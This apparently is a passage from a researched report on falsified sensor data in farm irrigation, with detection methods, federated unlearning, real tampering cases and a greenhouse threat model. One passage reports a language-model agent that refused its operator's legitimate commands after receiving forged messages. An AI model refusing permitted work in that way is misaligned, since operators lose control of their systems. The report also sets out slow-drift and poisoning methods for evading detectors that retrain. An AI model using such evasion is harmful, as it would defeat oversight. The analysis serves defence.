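A detector can learn what normal readings look like instead of using a physical model. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. One trained only on normal readings should reconstruct them well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly.

Benameur, Dahane and colleagues (2024), in *An Innovative Smart and Sustainable Low-Cost Irrigation System for Anomaly Detection*, trained autoencoders on sequences of six hourly readings. They set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the autoencoders' errors on the training data. Agronomists labelled 1,000 normal and 1,000 abnormal samples for the test. The team reported 90% accuracy for soil moisture, 95% for air temperature and 97% for air humidity.

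In a four-month soil record, the autoencoder flagged only peaks caused by irrigation or rain. The team presented this as an improvement over another type of network, which flagged many ordinary readings. But the peaks are real changes in the soil, and the system is designed to replace flagged values with the autoencoder's estimates.

Benameur and colleagues found that replacing 1,025 values recorded at a depth of 5 cm cut the mean squared error of their forecasts from 1.23 to 0.27. But removing real peaks also makes a record easier to forecast, so the improvement doesn't show that the replaced values were wrong.

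Normal soil moisture is hard to learn because it has no regular cycle. *Anomaly Detection and Segmentation in Measurement Signals on Edge Devices* examined more than 175,000 samples of soil temperature, moisture, acidity and solar power from seven sensor stations over a growing season. Temperature followed a clear daily pattern, but moisture depended on rain, terrain and the position of the sensor, and rain sometimes flooded the probe.

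A detector with 90% accuracy would also be less useful in practice than in the test, because half of the test samples were abnormal, whereas nearly all readings on a working farm are accurate. A network of 144 stations, like Indiana's, would send 13,824 readings a day if each station reported every 15 minutes. If the detector wrongly flagged a tenth of the accurate readings, it would raise about 1,380 false alarms a day. If one station sent only false readings and the detector caught 90% of them, it would raise 86 correct alarms a day, and about 94% of all alarms would be false.

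The 90% figure combines false alarms with missed anomalies, so the false-alarm rate can't be calculated from it alone. But with the threshold at the 95th percentile, 5% of the training data would trigger an alarm. If new readings triggered alarms at the same rate, the network would still produce about 690 false alarms a day.

Operators can reduce this number by requiring several alarms before they act. If each reading had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, three in a row would occur once in 1,000 times. But soil readings are not independent. After rain, a detector that treats wet soil as abnormal may flag every reading for hours. Waiting for several days of evidence, as the rain gauge study did, helps more but leaves more time for false readings to affect the model.

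### The recording artefact in Edge-IIoTset

Other detectors look for attacks in network traffic rather than in sensor readings. Many researchers test them on Edge-IIoTset, a collection of normal and malicious traffic from a laboratory network that included soil moisture sensors. Published scores often exceed 99%. *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (Galal, August 2026) showed that an artefact of how the traffic was recorded can produce such scores even when a detector is not recognising attacks.

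The dataset's creators processed normal and malicious traffic separately and then joined the results. When a message did not use a protocol, they filled that protocol's fields with zero. In four columns, they wrote this as "0" for normal traffic and "0.0" for attacks. Following the dataset's instructions turns the two spellings into different categories, so a program can classify every message correctly from the spelling in any one of these columns.

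Galal tested six standard classifiers on 15 splits of the data. When Galal followed the supplied instructions, five of them scored 100% on every split. After Galal removed the artefact and corrected other problems, macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.95. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Studies that left out the affected columns or used only the numeric ones avoid the artefact.

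Galal also rebuilt the dataset from the original recordings and tested six detectors on equipment they had not trained on. When the new device was a soil moisture sensor, five of the six remained at least 98.8% accurate, with normal and malicious traffic weighted equally. When the new device used Modbus, which many valve controllers use, two did no better than chance. A detector that works well on a farm's sensors may therefore fail when the farmer adds equipment that controls the water.

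Even the corrected scores don't show whether these detectors could find a falsified probe. Galal assumed that the attacker could change network traffic but not the physical measurements. If someone wets the soil around a probe, the probe still sends ordinary messages, so a detector that examines only traffic would miss the tampering. For this reason, Vakhnovskyi considers monitoring the growing conditions more valuable than monitoring the network.

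### Slow drift and detectors that retrain

Soil, crops and sensors change over a season, so many systems keep updating their baseline for normal readings. *Self-calibrating neuromorphic system for adaptive environmental sensing*, for example, describes a soil moisture system that adjusts to sensor drift with little human help. An attacker can exploit such updates by changing the readings slowly.

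Suppose the fifth probe is in soil that stays at 38 cbar, but someone raises its reading by 2 cbar a week. The detector sounds an alarm if the reading differs from its baseline by more than 6 cbar.

| Week | Reported (cbar) | Difference from last week | Difference from the start | Difference from the average of fields 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | – | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 40 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 44 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
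| 4 | 46 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| 7 | 52 | 2 | 14 | 19 |

If the detector updates its baseline every week, the difference is always 2 cbar, so the detector never raises an alarm. The probe's reading passes 50 cbar in week seven, which opens the valve if the field has its own valve. With a fixed baseline, the detector raises an alarm in week four, but it would also do so if the soil really dried by 2 cbar a week.

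Comparing the probe with its neighbours separates these two cases. If all five fields dry at the same rate, the fifth reading stays 5 cbar above the average of the others. If only the fifth reading rises, the difference grows, and in week four it is 8 cbar larger than usual. The system must keep the original 5 cbar as its reference, because if it updated that figure every week, the drift would go undetected again. Even then, an attacker can add up to 6 cbar indefinitely without being detected.

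The attack is much slower if the five fields share a valve. The fifth probe has to report more than 118 cbar to open it, which would take 41 weeks at a drift of 2 cbar a week. If the true average were already 48 cbar, the same drift would open the valve in week six.

Vakhnovskyi describes the same threat in greenhouses, where plant growth and seasonal heating help hide the attack. He recommends keeping a model trained when the equipment was first installed and never retraining it. That advice comes from a threat analysis, but related experimental work exists. According to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai studied attacks on industrial detectors that learn continuously, and Rubinstein and colleagues showed that poisoning can shift what a detector treats as normal.

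A farm could use both kinds of baseline. The updated one would catch sudden changes without reacting to the season. A departure from the fixed one would prompt someone to check the probe in the field with a handheld instrument. If the check showed that the probe was accurate, the operator could then move the fixed baseline.

### Trust scores and quarantine

A system that suspects a sensor does not have to ignore it completely. It can give each device a trust score and reduce the influence of those with low scores. If the fifth probe has a tenth of the normal weight, a false reading of 138 cbar gives

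(30 + 32 + 34 + 36 + 0.1 × 138) / 4.1 = 35.6 cbar

To open the valve, the probe would have to report more than 730 cbar, which is far beyond its range. But if the field is actually dry, the probe's accurate readings have just as little influence. An attacker could also report accurately for months to earn a high score before falsifying data.

*Mitigating adversarial attacks in federated learning based network traffic classification applications* (Ariffin et al., 2025) combines trust scores from attestation with an averaging method that adapts to suspicious updates. The test used models that classify internet traffic, with some clients training on false labels. Accuracy fell by 5.33% with this method and by 99.6% with the methods it was compared against. A falsified soil probe would be harder to identify this way, because the software on its station is intact and would pass attestation.

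Quarantine goes further by keeping a device's readings out of every shared model and decision. The system should still record them, since they may show when the falsification began. The hard part is deciding when to quarantine a device. If a detector had an independent 10% chance of flagging each accurate reading, and a single alarm were enough for quarantine, an uncompromised station sending 96 readings a day would have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of avoiding quarantine for a day, and almost the whole network would be quarantined within that time.

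#### When a defending system trusts nothing

An attacker may even want the system to isolate too many sensors. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, observed this in a home automation system where three software agents built on language models controlled lights and other devices through a shared message channel. The channel did not verify senders and accepted all four kinds of malicious message the team tried, including replayed commands and messages with a false sender.

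In one incident, a defending agent received obviously forged messages. It couldn't tell them from genuine ones, so it treated the whole channel as compromised and refused its operator's commands. A human administrator had to confirm the commands through Telegram, a separate messaging service, before the agent would cooperate again. The team doesn't report how often this happens.

Someone could cause similar trouble on a farm with a crude, easily noticed falsification. If the irrigation system responded to one false sensor by rejecting data from every probe on the same gateway, the grower would lose all the accurate readings too. Quarantining devices individually limits this damage. The operator also needs a separate, authenticated way to control the valves.

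### Watering a field without its sensor

Isolating a probe leaves the system without data for that field. A door lock can stay locked when information is missing. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed rule, applied outside the language model, that blocked commands if a required reading was missing or too old. The rule stopped all 682 unauthorised commands in the test and allowed all 150 authorised ones. It assumes that the sensor readings have not been falsified, and blocking commands is safe only when inaction is safe.

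Keeping an irrigation valve shut can kill a crop. Vakhnovskyi estimates that plants with roots in open air suffer within minutes of losing irrigation, and those in rockwool, a fibrous growing material, within 6 to 24 hours. Crops in open fields usually last longer because soil stores more water. During an attack on a greenhouse, he advises staff to cut outside connections, switch affected equipment to manual control and take measurements with handheld instruments rather than shut down the control system.

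A sensible default for an unmonitored field is a limited irrigation schedule based on the weather. If the crop uses about 35 mm of water a week and 10 mm of rain has fallen, the controller would apply 25 mm. Koçyiğit and colleagues mention a fallback of this kind in the Sydney park, where the system can use estimated evapotranspiration in zones with little sensor data. The weather data must come from a source the attacker cannot change, and the operator should still inspect the field.

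In the Sydney park, a small network estimates a flagged sensor's missing readings from a neighbouring probe. It is trained on the flagged sensor's own recent readings, so if those were false, it would learn to reproduce them. The team's test did not cover this case, because in their simulated failure the sensor stopped reporting. After a falsification, the system should train the replacement only on data from before the falsification began.

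### Rollback, retraining and unlearning

Removing the sensor does not remove what a shared model has learned from it. If the model is a simple average, an operator can subtract the false contribution exactly. In the five-probe example, the readings total 270 cbar. Subtracting the false 138 leaves 132, and dividing by the four remaining probes gives 33 cbar. Subtraction does not work for a neural network trained over many rounds, because every later update started from weights that the false data had already changed.

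The simplest repair is to roll back to a model saved before the attack, but if the false readings drift slowly, the alarm may come long after the attack began. In the example above, the false readings began in week one, but the fixed baseline triggers an alarm only in week four. The model saved in week three would already have been trained on readings up to 6 cbar too high. In the rain gauge tests, average detection delays ranged from 10 days to more than four months, so a farm should keep saved models for at least a season. It also needs old copies of calibration constants, learned policies and detector baselines.

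Repeating the lost training can take hours on a slow radio link. Galal calculated that five clients training a model with 28,450 weights for 20 rounds over LoRaWAN, a common farm radio network, would need 4.6 hours of continuous transmission. Legal limits on airtime would make the process longer. But the Indiana soil model had only about 800 weights, and by the same calculation, five stations could retrain it with about eight minutes of transmission. Full retraining is probably practical for a small model if the stations have kept their accurate data.

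Unlearning is meant to remove one client's influence from a model without retraining it from scratch. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, keep a short record of the malicious client's updates and use it to calculate changes that counteract them. The other clients then train for a few more rounds. On three standard datasets, the model recovered about as well as with full retraining, in far fewer rounds. Federated averaging has a privacy advantage because the server can discard clients' updates, but this method requires the server to keep them.

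*FedUP* (2025) instead starts from the average of the honest clients' models and sets selected weights to zero. This also removes some of what honest clients contributed, so they need extra training rounds to restore it. According to the paper, the number of extra rounds is hard to predict.

Unlearning works only if the operator has found every compromised client. Wang, Liu and Ma (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* that malicious clients can send updates during unlearning that keep the model poisoned. They also designed a defence in which the server estimates what each client's update should be and filters out estimates that seem inaccurate. A station where only the probe is falsified could not craft malicious updates, but it could keep training on false readings during unlearning.

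Unlearning can also fail when copies of the removed data remain elsewhere in the training data. *Data Duplication* (2025) tested this on images of handwritten digits, and the attack succeeded whether the server removed one client or two. On a farm, the same could happen without a second attacker if software used a false probe's readings to fill gaps in a neighbour's record. Those values would remain in the neighbour's training data after the probe's own data had been removed. The operator would have to find and delete them before either retraining or unlearning could work.

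## Incidents, tampering cases and threat assessments

Researchers staged or calculated every attack described so far. Outside the laboratory, people have tampered with environmental sensors for money, and a US court has sentenced some of them. None of the prosecutions, news reports or government documents discussed below describes a confirmed case of a falsified soil sensor steering a shared model. The closest cases involve tampering with rain gauges in Colorado and Kansas and, if the suspicions are correct, with a thermometer at a Paris airport.

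### Rain gauges and crop insurance

Two farmers from Springfield, Colorado, pleaded guilty to criminal charges over a scheme to make the area look drier than it was, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*. Between July 2016 and June 2017, they and others covered rain gauges, filled them with silicone, cut their wires or tipped over the buckets inside. A federal insurance programme pays farmers when rainfall is unusually low, so missing rain from the record made payments more likely. One farmer was sentenced to two months in prison and the other to six. Together they had to pay $3.1 million in restitution and agreed to pay another $3.5 million to settle civil claims.

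The insurance made cheating very profitable. The Colorado Sun (2024) reports that a policy might cost $200 for every $2,000 of potential payout, with the government covering about half the cost, so a full payout would return about 20 times what the farmer had paid. Payouts also depend only on measured rain, so a farmer can collect one even when the grass has grown well. By the end of June 2017, the conspirators had received about $3 million.

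The conspirators needed no technical skill. Each rain gauge contains a small bucket that tips and sends an electrical signal for every hundredth of an inch of rain, and covering the gauge with a cake pan stops the signal. They had to act only when rain was coming, and one farmhand's job was to cover a group of gauges just before storms.

#### From one gauge to the whole grid

The insurance uses rainfall estimates for squares of a grid rather than any single gauge's reading. According to slides in the USDA Risk Management Agency's *Rainfall Index (RI) Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage (PRF) Technology* (2017), government scientists interpolate each square's daily rainfall from at least four nearby stations, giving closer stations more weight. Each square is a quarter of a degree across, or about 17 miles from north to south. The total for two months becomes an index in which 100 is the historical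 average.

Suppose four stations have equal weight, rainfall is exactly average, and one gauge records no rain for two months. The index drops from 100 to 75, which triggers a policy that pays out below 80. If rainfall is 30% above average, one blocked gauge lowers the index only to 97.5, but two lower it to 65, which is enough for a payout.

The false figure then affects everyone insured in that square. They all receive payments without filing a claim, as the USDA Risk Management Agency's *Pasture, Rangeland, Forage* explains. Some farmers may therefore have profited from the fraud unknowingly, and The Colorado Sun reports that investigators had to take care not to implicate them.

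The same rainfall data fed US drought assessments and a government project that forecasts soil moisture. The false zeros may have reached those too, although no such effect appears in the prosecutors' account.

The programme's design makes it difficult to trace the error to a gauge. According to the USDA Risk Management Agency's *Summary Overview of Rainfall Index Insurance plan for Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage* (2024), nobody can trace the grid figure to one station, and the programme treats the data as "conclusively presumed to be accurate". The agency does not learn which stations contributed, much as a federated server may not know which client sent an update.

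#### Why the automatic checks could miss it

The 2017 slides list several checks on the gauges. One rejects a reading more than five standard deviations from normal for the date. A false zero will almost never fail this check, because daily rainfall varies widely and most days are dry. Another check uses radar to find false zeros, but mainly at stations in a volunteer observer network.

The neighbour check can be made to discard working gauges, although it looks stronger. It discards a station that differs too much from more than half of the others in a one-degree box. Suppose a box has five stations, a storm drops the same amount of rain on each, and that amount exceeds the allowed difference.

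| Blocked gauges | Others that disagree with a blocked gauge | Others that disagree with a working gauge | Gauges discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | The blocked one |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | The two blocked ones |
| 3 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | The two working ones |

With three gauges blocked, the check removes all evidence of the storm. This may have happened in some places, because the conspirators tampered with many gauges over a wide area. However, no published account shows which readings passed the checks.

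As far as is known, people noticed the problem before any check did. Weather staff saw storms pass over gauges that recorded no rain, and on New Year's Day 2017 a maintenance crew found cut wires in Syracuse, Kansas. By the end of April, more than a dozen repair tickets had followed. The head of the regional weather office and her staff still suspected faulty gauges, and she told The Colorado Sun that it had not occurred to them that people were responsible. Federal crop insurance investigators had meanwhile seen warning signs in the insurance data, and they contacted the weather office in early 2017.

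That was months before the end of June, by which time the conspirators had their money. Detecting a bad sensor does not by itself keep its readings out of the shared figure, and here they were not excluded in time. The two farmers were not criminally indicted until May 2023. By then the farmhand had become a whistleblower and claimed that the tampering dated back to at least 2010. Time limits prevented prosecutors from pursuing much of the earlier tampering, which remains an allegation.

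The programme still depends on interpolated gauge readings. According to the USDA Risk Management Agency's *Rainfall Index*, some of the programme's policies will use data from a different federal centre starting with the 2027 crop year, but scientists there will also convert gauge reports into grid figures.

### The Paris airport thermometer

The Paris case is more recent and much less certain. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, settled bets on the city's daily high using one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, the station recorded sudden temperature jumps that set the day's maximum. On the second evening, the temperature rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*.

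*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that bets on the two jumps won $14,000 and $20,000. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a police complaint for tampering. Members of a weather forum guessed that somebody had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody had confirmed a cause when these reports appeared in April, so the tampering is suspected rather than proven.

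No neighbouring station recorded a similar temperature change, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), a Greek newspaper report. Humidity at the airport also fell abruptly during the second jump. Heating air lowers its relative humidity, so this fits warm air at the station better than a faulty thermometer. A check comparing the station's thermometer and humidity sensor might therefore have found them consistent, as it might with two soil probes in the same wetted patch.

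The bets depended on the daily maximum, which is about the easiest summary statistic to falsify. If the reading was 5 °C too high for all 12 minutes, the daily mean rose by only 0.04 °C, but the maximum rose by about 3 °C. Taking the median of three stations would have filtered out the jump. An irrigation controller that opens a valve after one dry reading has the same weakness as the maximum.

Volunteers from the French weather association Infoclimat noticed the first jump the same evening. A meteorologist whose firm certifies weather insurance at the airport also reported the data, and told The Straits Times that he watches the station closely because those policies pay out based on its readings. But the bet still paid out, and the second jump came nine days later. On 19 April, Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget, another airport near Paris, but it still relies on a single station.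 According to Ta Nea, it did not reverse the payments.

### Recorded attacks on farms and food companies

Official statistics on farm cyberattacks cover a different kind of crime from sensor falsification. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a report on the food and agriculture sector, on 19 November 2026. In it, the auditors warn that an attack on automated systems could leave crops underwatered or overwatered, but they do not cite a case of this.

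The Food and Ag-ISAC, an industry body that shares information about threats, counted 167 ransomware incidents in 2023, 206 in 2024, 295 in 2025 and 227 in 2026 up to July. In these attacks, criminals lock a victim's files or systems and demand payment to release them. MeriTalk's *GAO Urges USDA and FDA to Step Up Food Sector Cyber Preparedness* gives the counts for every year except 2024, which comes from American Greatness, a news site.

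These numbers differ from other accounts. From 206 to 295 is a rise of 43%, but Johnson reports in *Food and ag sector weathers more ransomware attacks* that the same industry body gave the rise as nearly 23%. Vakhnovskyi cites 265 incidents for 2025 and calls this more than double the 2023 figure, but 265 is only 59% above the 167 that GAO relays. The body may have revised its counts as it learned of more attacks, but all versions show an increase.

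None of them provides much information about falsified sensors. Extortionists have to announce themselves to get paid, so their attacks are relatively easy to count, while someone who falsifies a reading usually needs it to go unnoticed. A rise in ransomware shows that criminals can get into farm and food systems, but not that they have changed any measurements.

Some attacks have still caused physical harm. Help Net Security's *The food supply chain has a cybersecurity problem* (2025) describes a ransomware attack on a Swiss dairy farm that affected the data from a milking robot and led to the loss of a pregnant cow. The harm came from lost data rather than false data. GAO's *Grocery Store Attacks Highlight a Growing Food Safety Concern—Cybersecurity* describes how attackers remotely raised the temperature of refrigerators and freezers at hundreds of European supermarkets in October 2026.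 Food spoiled and some equipment caused fires. This attack is more like tampering with an irrigation valve than with a soil probe, because the attackers changed what the machines did.

US agencies have also warned, MeriTalk reports, that supermarket operators might not know their food was too warm if attackers interfered with the systems that monitor cold storage. Similarly, a grower whose probe falsely reports moist soil might not know that the soil is dry.

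### Why a soil case might go unrecorded

An incident list can contain only tampering that someone has noticed, recognised as deliberate and made public. A falsified soil probe could go unnoticed, be mistaken for an accidental fault or never be publicly reported.

Soil readings are harder to check independently than weather readings. In Colorado, staff could see storm clouds and pull silicone out of a gauge's funnel. In Paris, there were other stations to compare against and a forum of weather enthusiasts. Nobody else is observing the soil water tension 30 cm down in one field, and water poured around a probe leaves little trace once the soil dries. A grower who does notice wrong readings will naturally suspect a broken sensor, as professional meteorologists did with gauges that somebody had deliberately damaged.

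Financial evidence also helped reveal the tampering. Investigators in Colorado could look through insurance records, and the Paris bets drew attention because their volume was more than double the usual level. A few unnecessary irrigations waste water and electricity but leave no suspicious payment.

Even a recognised attack may go unreported. In *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Food and Agriculture Sector*, Kulkarni, Wang and colleagues (2024) compiled 30 incidents from 2011 to 2023 and noted that organisations sometimes choose not to report attacks because reporting them could harm their reputation and finances. The US Food and Drug Administration told GAO that food and farm companies had no dedicated way to report cyber incidents to the agency.

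Kulkarni and colleagues also included only attacks "launched from cyberspace", which would exclude putting a cake pan on a rain gauge or pouring a bucket of water on a soil probe. Their review lists false data sent to farm sensor networks among the scenarios described by the US Department of Homeland Security. It lists these scenarios separately from events.

A simpler explanation for the missing case is that few people have a reason to falsify a soil probe. The Colorado farmers had an insurance policy and the Paris bettors had a stake, and both stood to be paid if a measurement crossed a threshold. A soil reading usually only controls irrigation. Flooding a neighbour's field earns nothing, and farmers who falsify their own probes mostly damage their own crops.

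The motive to falsify a reading is stronger where the reading determines who gets something scarce. If several growers share a limited water supply and a controller divides it according to soil tension, each has a reason to make their soil appear dry. Insurance that paid out on measured soil moisture would create the same incentive as in Colorado, and the sensor might be on the policyholder's own land. A resentful employee or an extortionist might also falsify readings to damage a crop, without gaining from the false reading itself. Systems with shared water or money at stake therefore deserve more scrutiny than a single farm running its own pump.

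### The April 2026 greenhouse threat model

Vakhnovskyi's analysis of greenhouses and indoor farms addresses the learning systems that the incident records leave out. It lists 123 threats and proposes five attacks on components that learn or optimise:

- making climate controllers unstable when a neural network adjusts their settings
- slowly shifting what an anomaly detector treats as normal
- spreading corrupted learning from one facility to others
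- choosing growing schedules that harm the plants while appearing acceptable to the software
- falsifying the rewards of a program that learns to save energy.

The total of 123 is less informative than it looks because it depends on how the system is divided. Vakhnovskyi divided it into 25 parts, such as sensor types and communication channels, and considered six categories of threat for each, including tampering and impersonation. That gives 150 combinations, regardless of how likely each attack is. One earlier study cited in the paper found 58 threats to open-field farming, and another found 126 to smart greenhouses.

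#### Reasons to take it seriously

The analysis is based on IOGRUCloud, a working commercial platform that had run for more than seven years and served over 30 facilities. It learns controller settings, seasonal templates and anomaly baselines at one facility and deploys them at others. An attacker who shifted a baseline at the first greenhouse might therefore weaken detection in greenhouses they had never entered. Rain gauge data spread through a grid in a similar way, without machine learning.

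Research in other fields also supports two of the proposed attacks, baseline drift and false rewards. The experiments on jointly trained weather models are relevant to the spread between facilities, but the size of the effect there is in doubt.

The vendor survey suggests that the industry has had little outside scrutiny. Vakhnovskyi found only one entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities across ten suppliers of greenhouse controls. None of the ten pays outside researchers for reporting flaws, and none is certified under IEC 62443, the main security standard for industrial control systems. The low count is more likely due to few people having looked for flaws than to the products being secure. In building automation, which uses some of the same protocols, one widely used framework received 13 critical entries in 2025.

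The survey is based on what vendors have made public, not on tests of their products. It therefore cannot distinguish a supplier with good security but no certificate from a careless one.

#### Reasons for doubt

Vakhnovskyi did not carry out the five attacks, so the paper cannot show how much false data they would need or whether an operator would notice. The severity scores are also judgements, made by rating each threat from 1 to 10 on five scales.

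The platform has safeguards that could block some of these routes. Its controllers can run without the cloud, the network that tunes them is supposed to have a mathematical guarantee of stability, and a hardware timer can reset them. An attack meant to make a controller unstable would have to get around that guarantee, but the guarantee comes from the same paper, and such proofs normally assume that the sensor reports the actual temperature.

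Vakhnovskyi works for IOGRU, the company behind the platform, so he had access to details that outsiders rarely see. He published weaknesses in his own employer's type of product, and he also has a commercial interest in greenhouse security. He presents the five attacks as new, and he describes the attack on growing schedules as the first reported one to target a living organism through machine learning. Baseline drift and false rewards are new mainly in that they apply known attacks to greenhouses.

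The paper's scope also fits poorly with the cases on record. It covers physical access to sensors and considers attackers including criminals, technicians, suppliers and foreign states, but it excludes both financial fraud and the use of locks and fences. The rain gauge conspirators were ordinary customers of an insurance programme who walked up to unguarded instruments. After that case, the weather service discussed fencing the Springfield gauge.

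The company could resolve some of the uncertainty with little effort and without risking a crop. The platform already includes a simulated copy of a greenhouse for testing growing recipes. The company could feed that copy false readings from one sensor, pass the resulting settings and baselines to a second simulated greenhouse, and measure what changes there.
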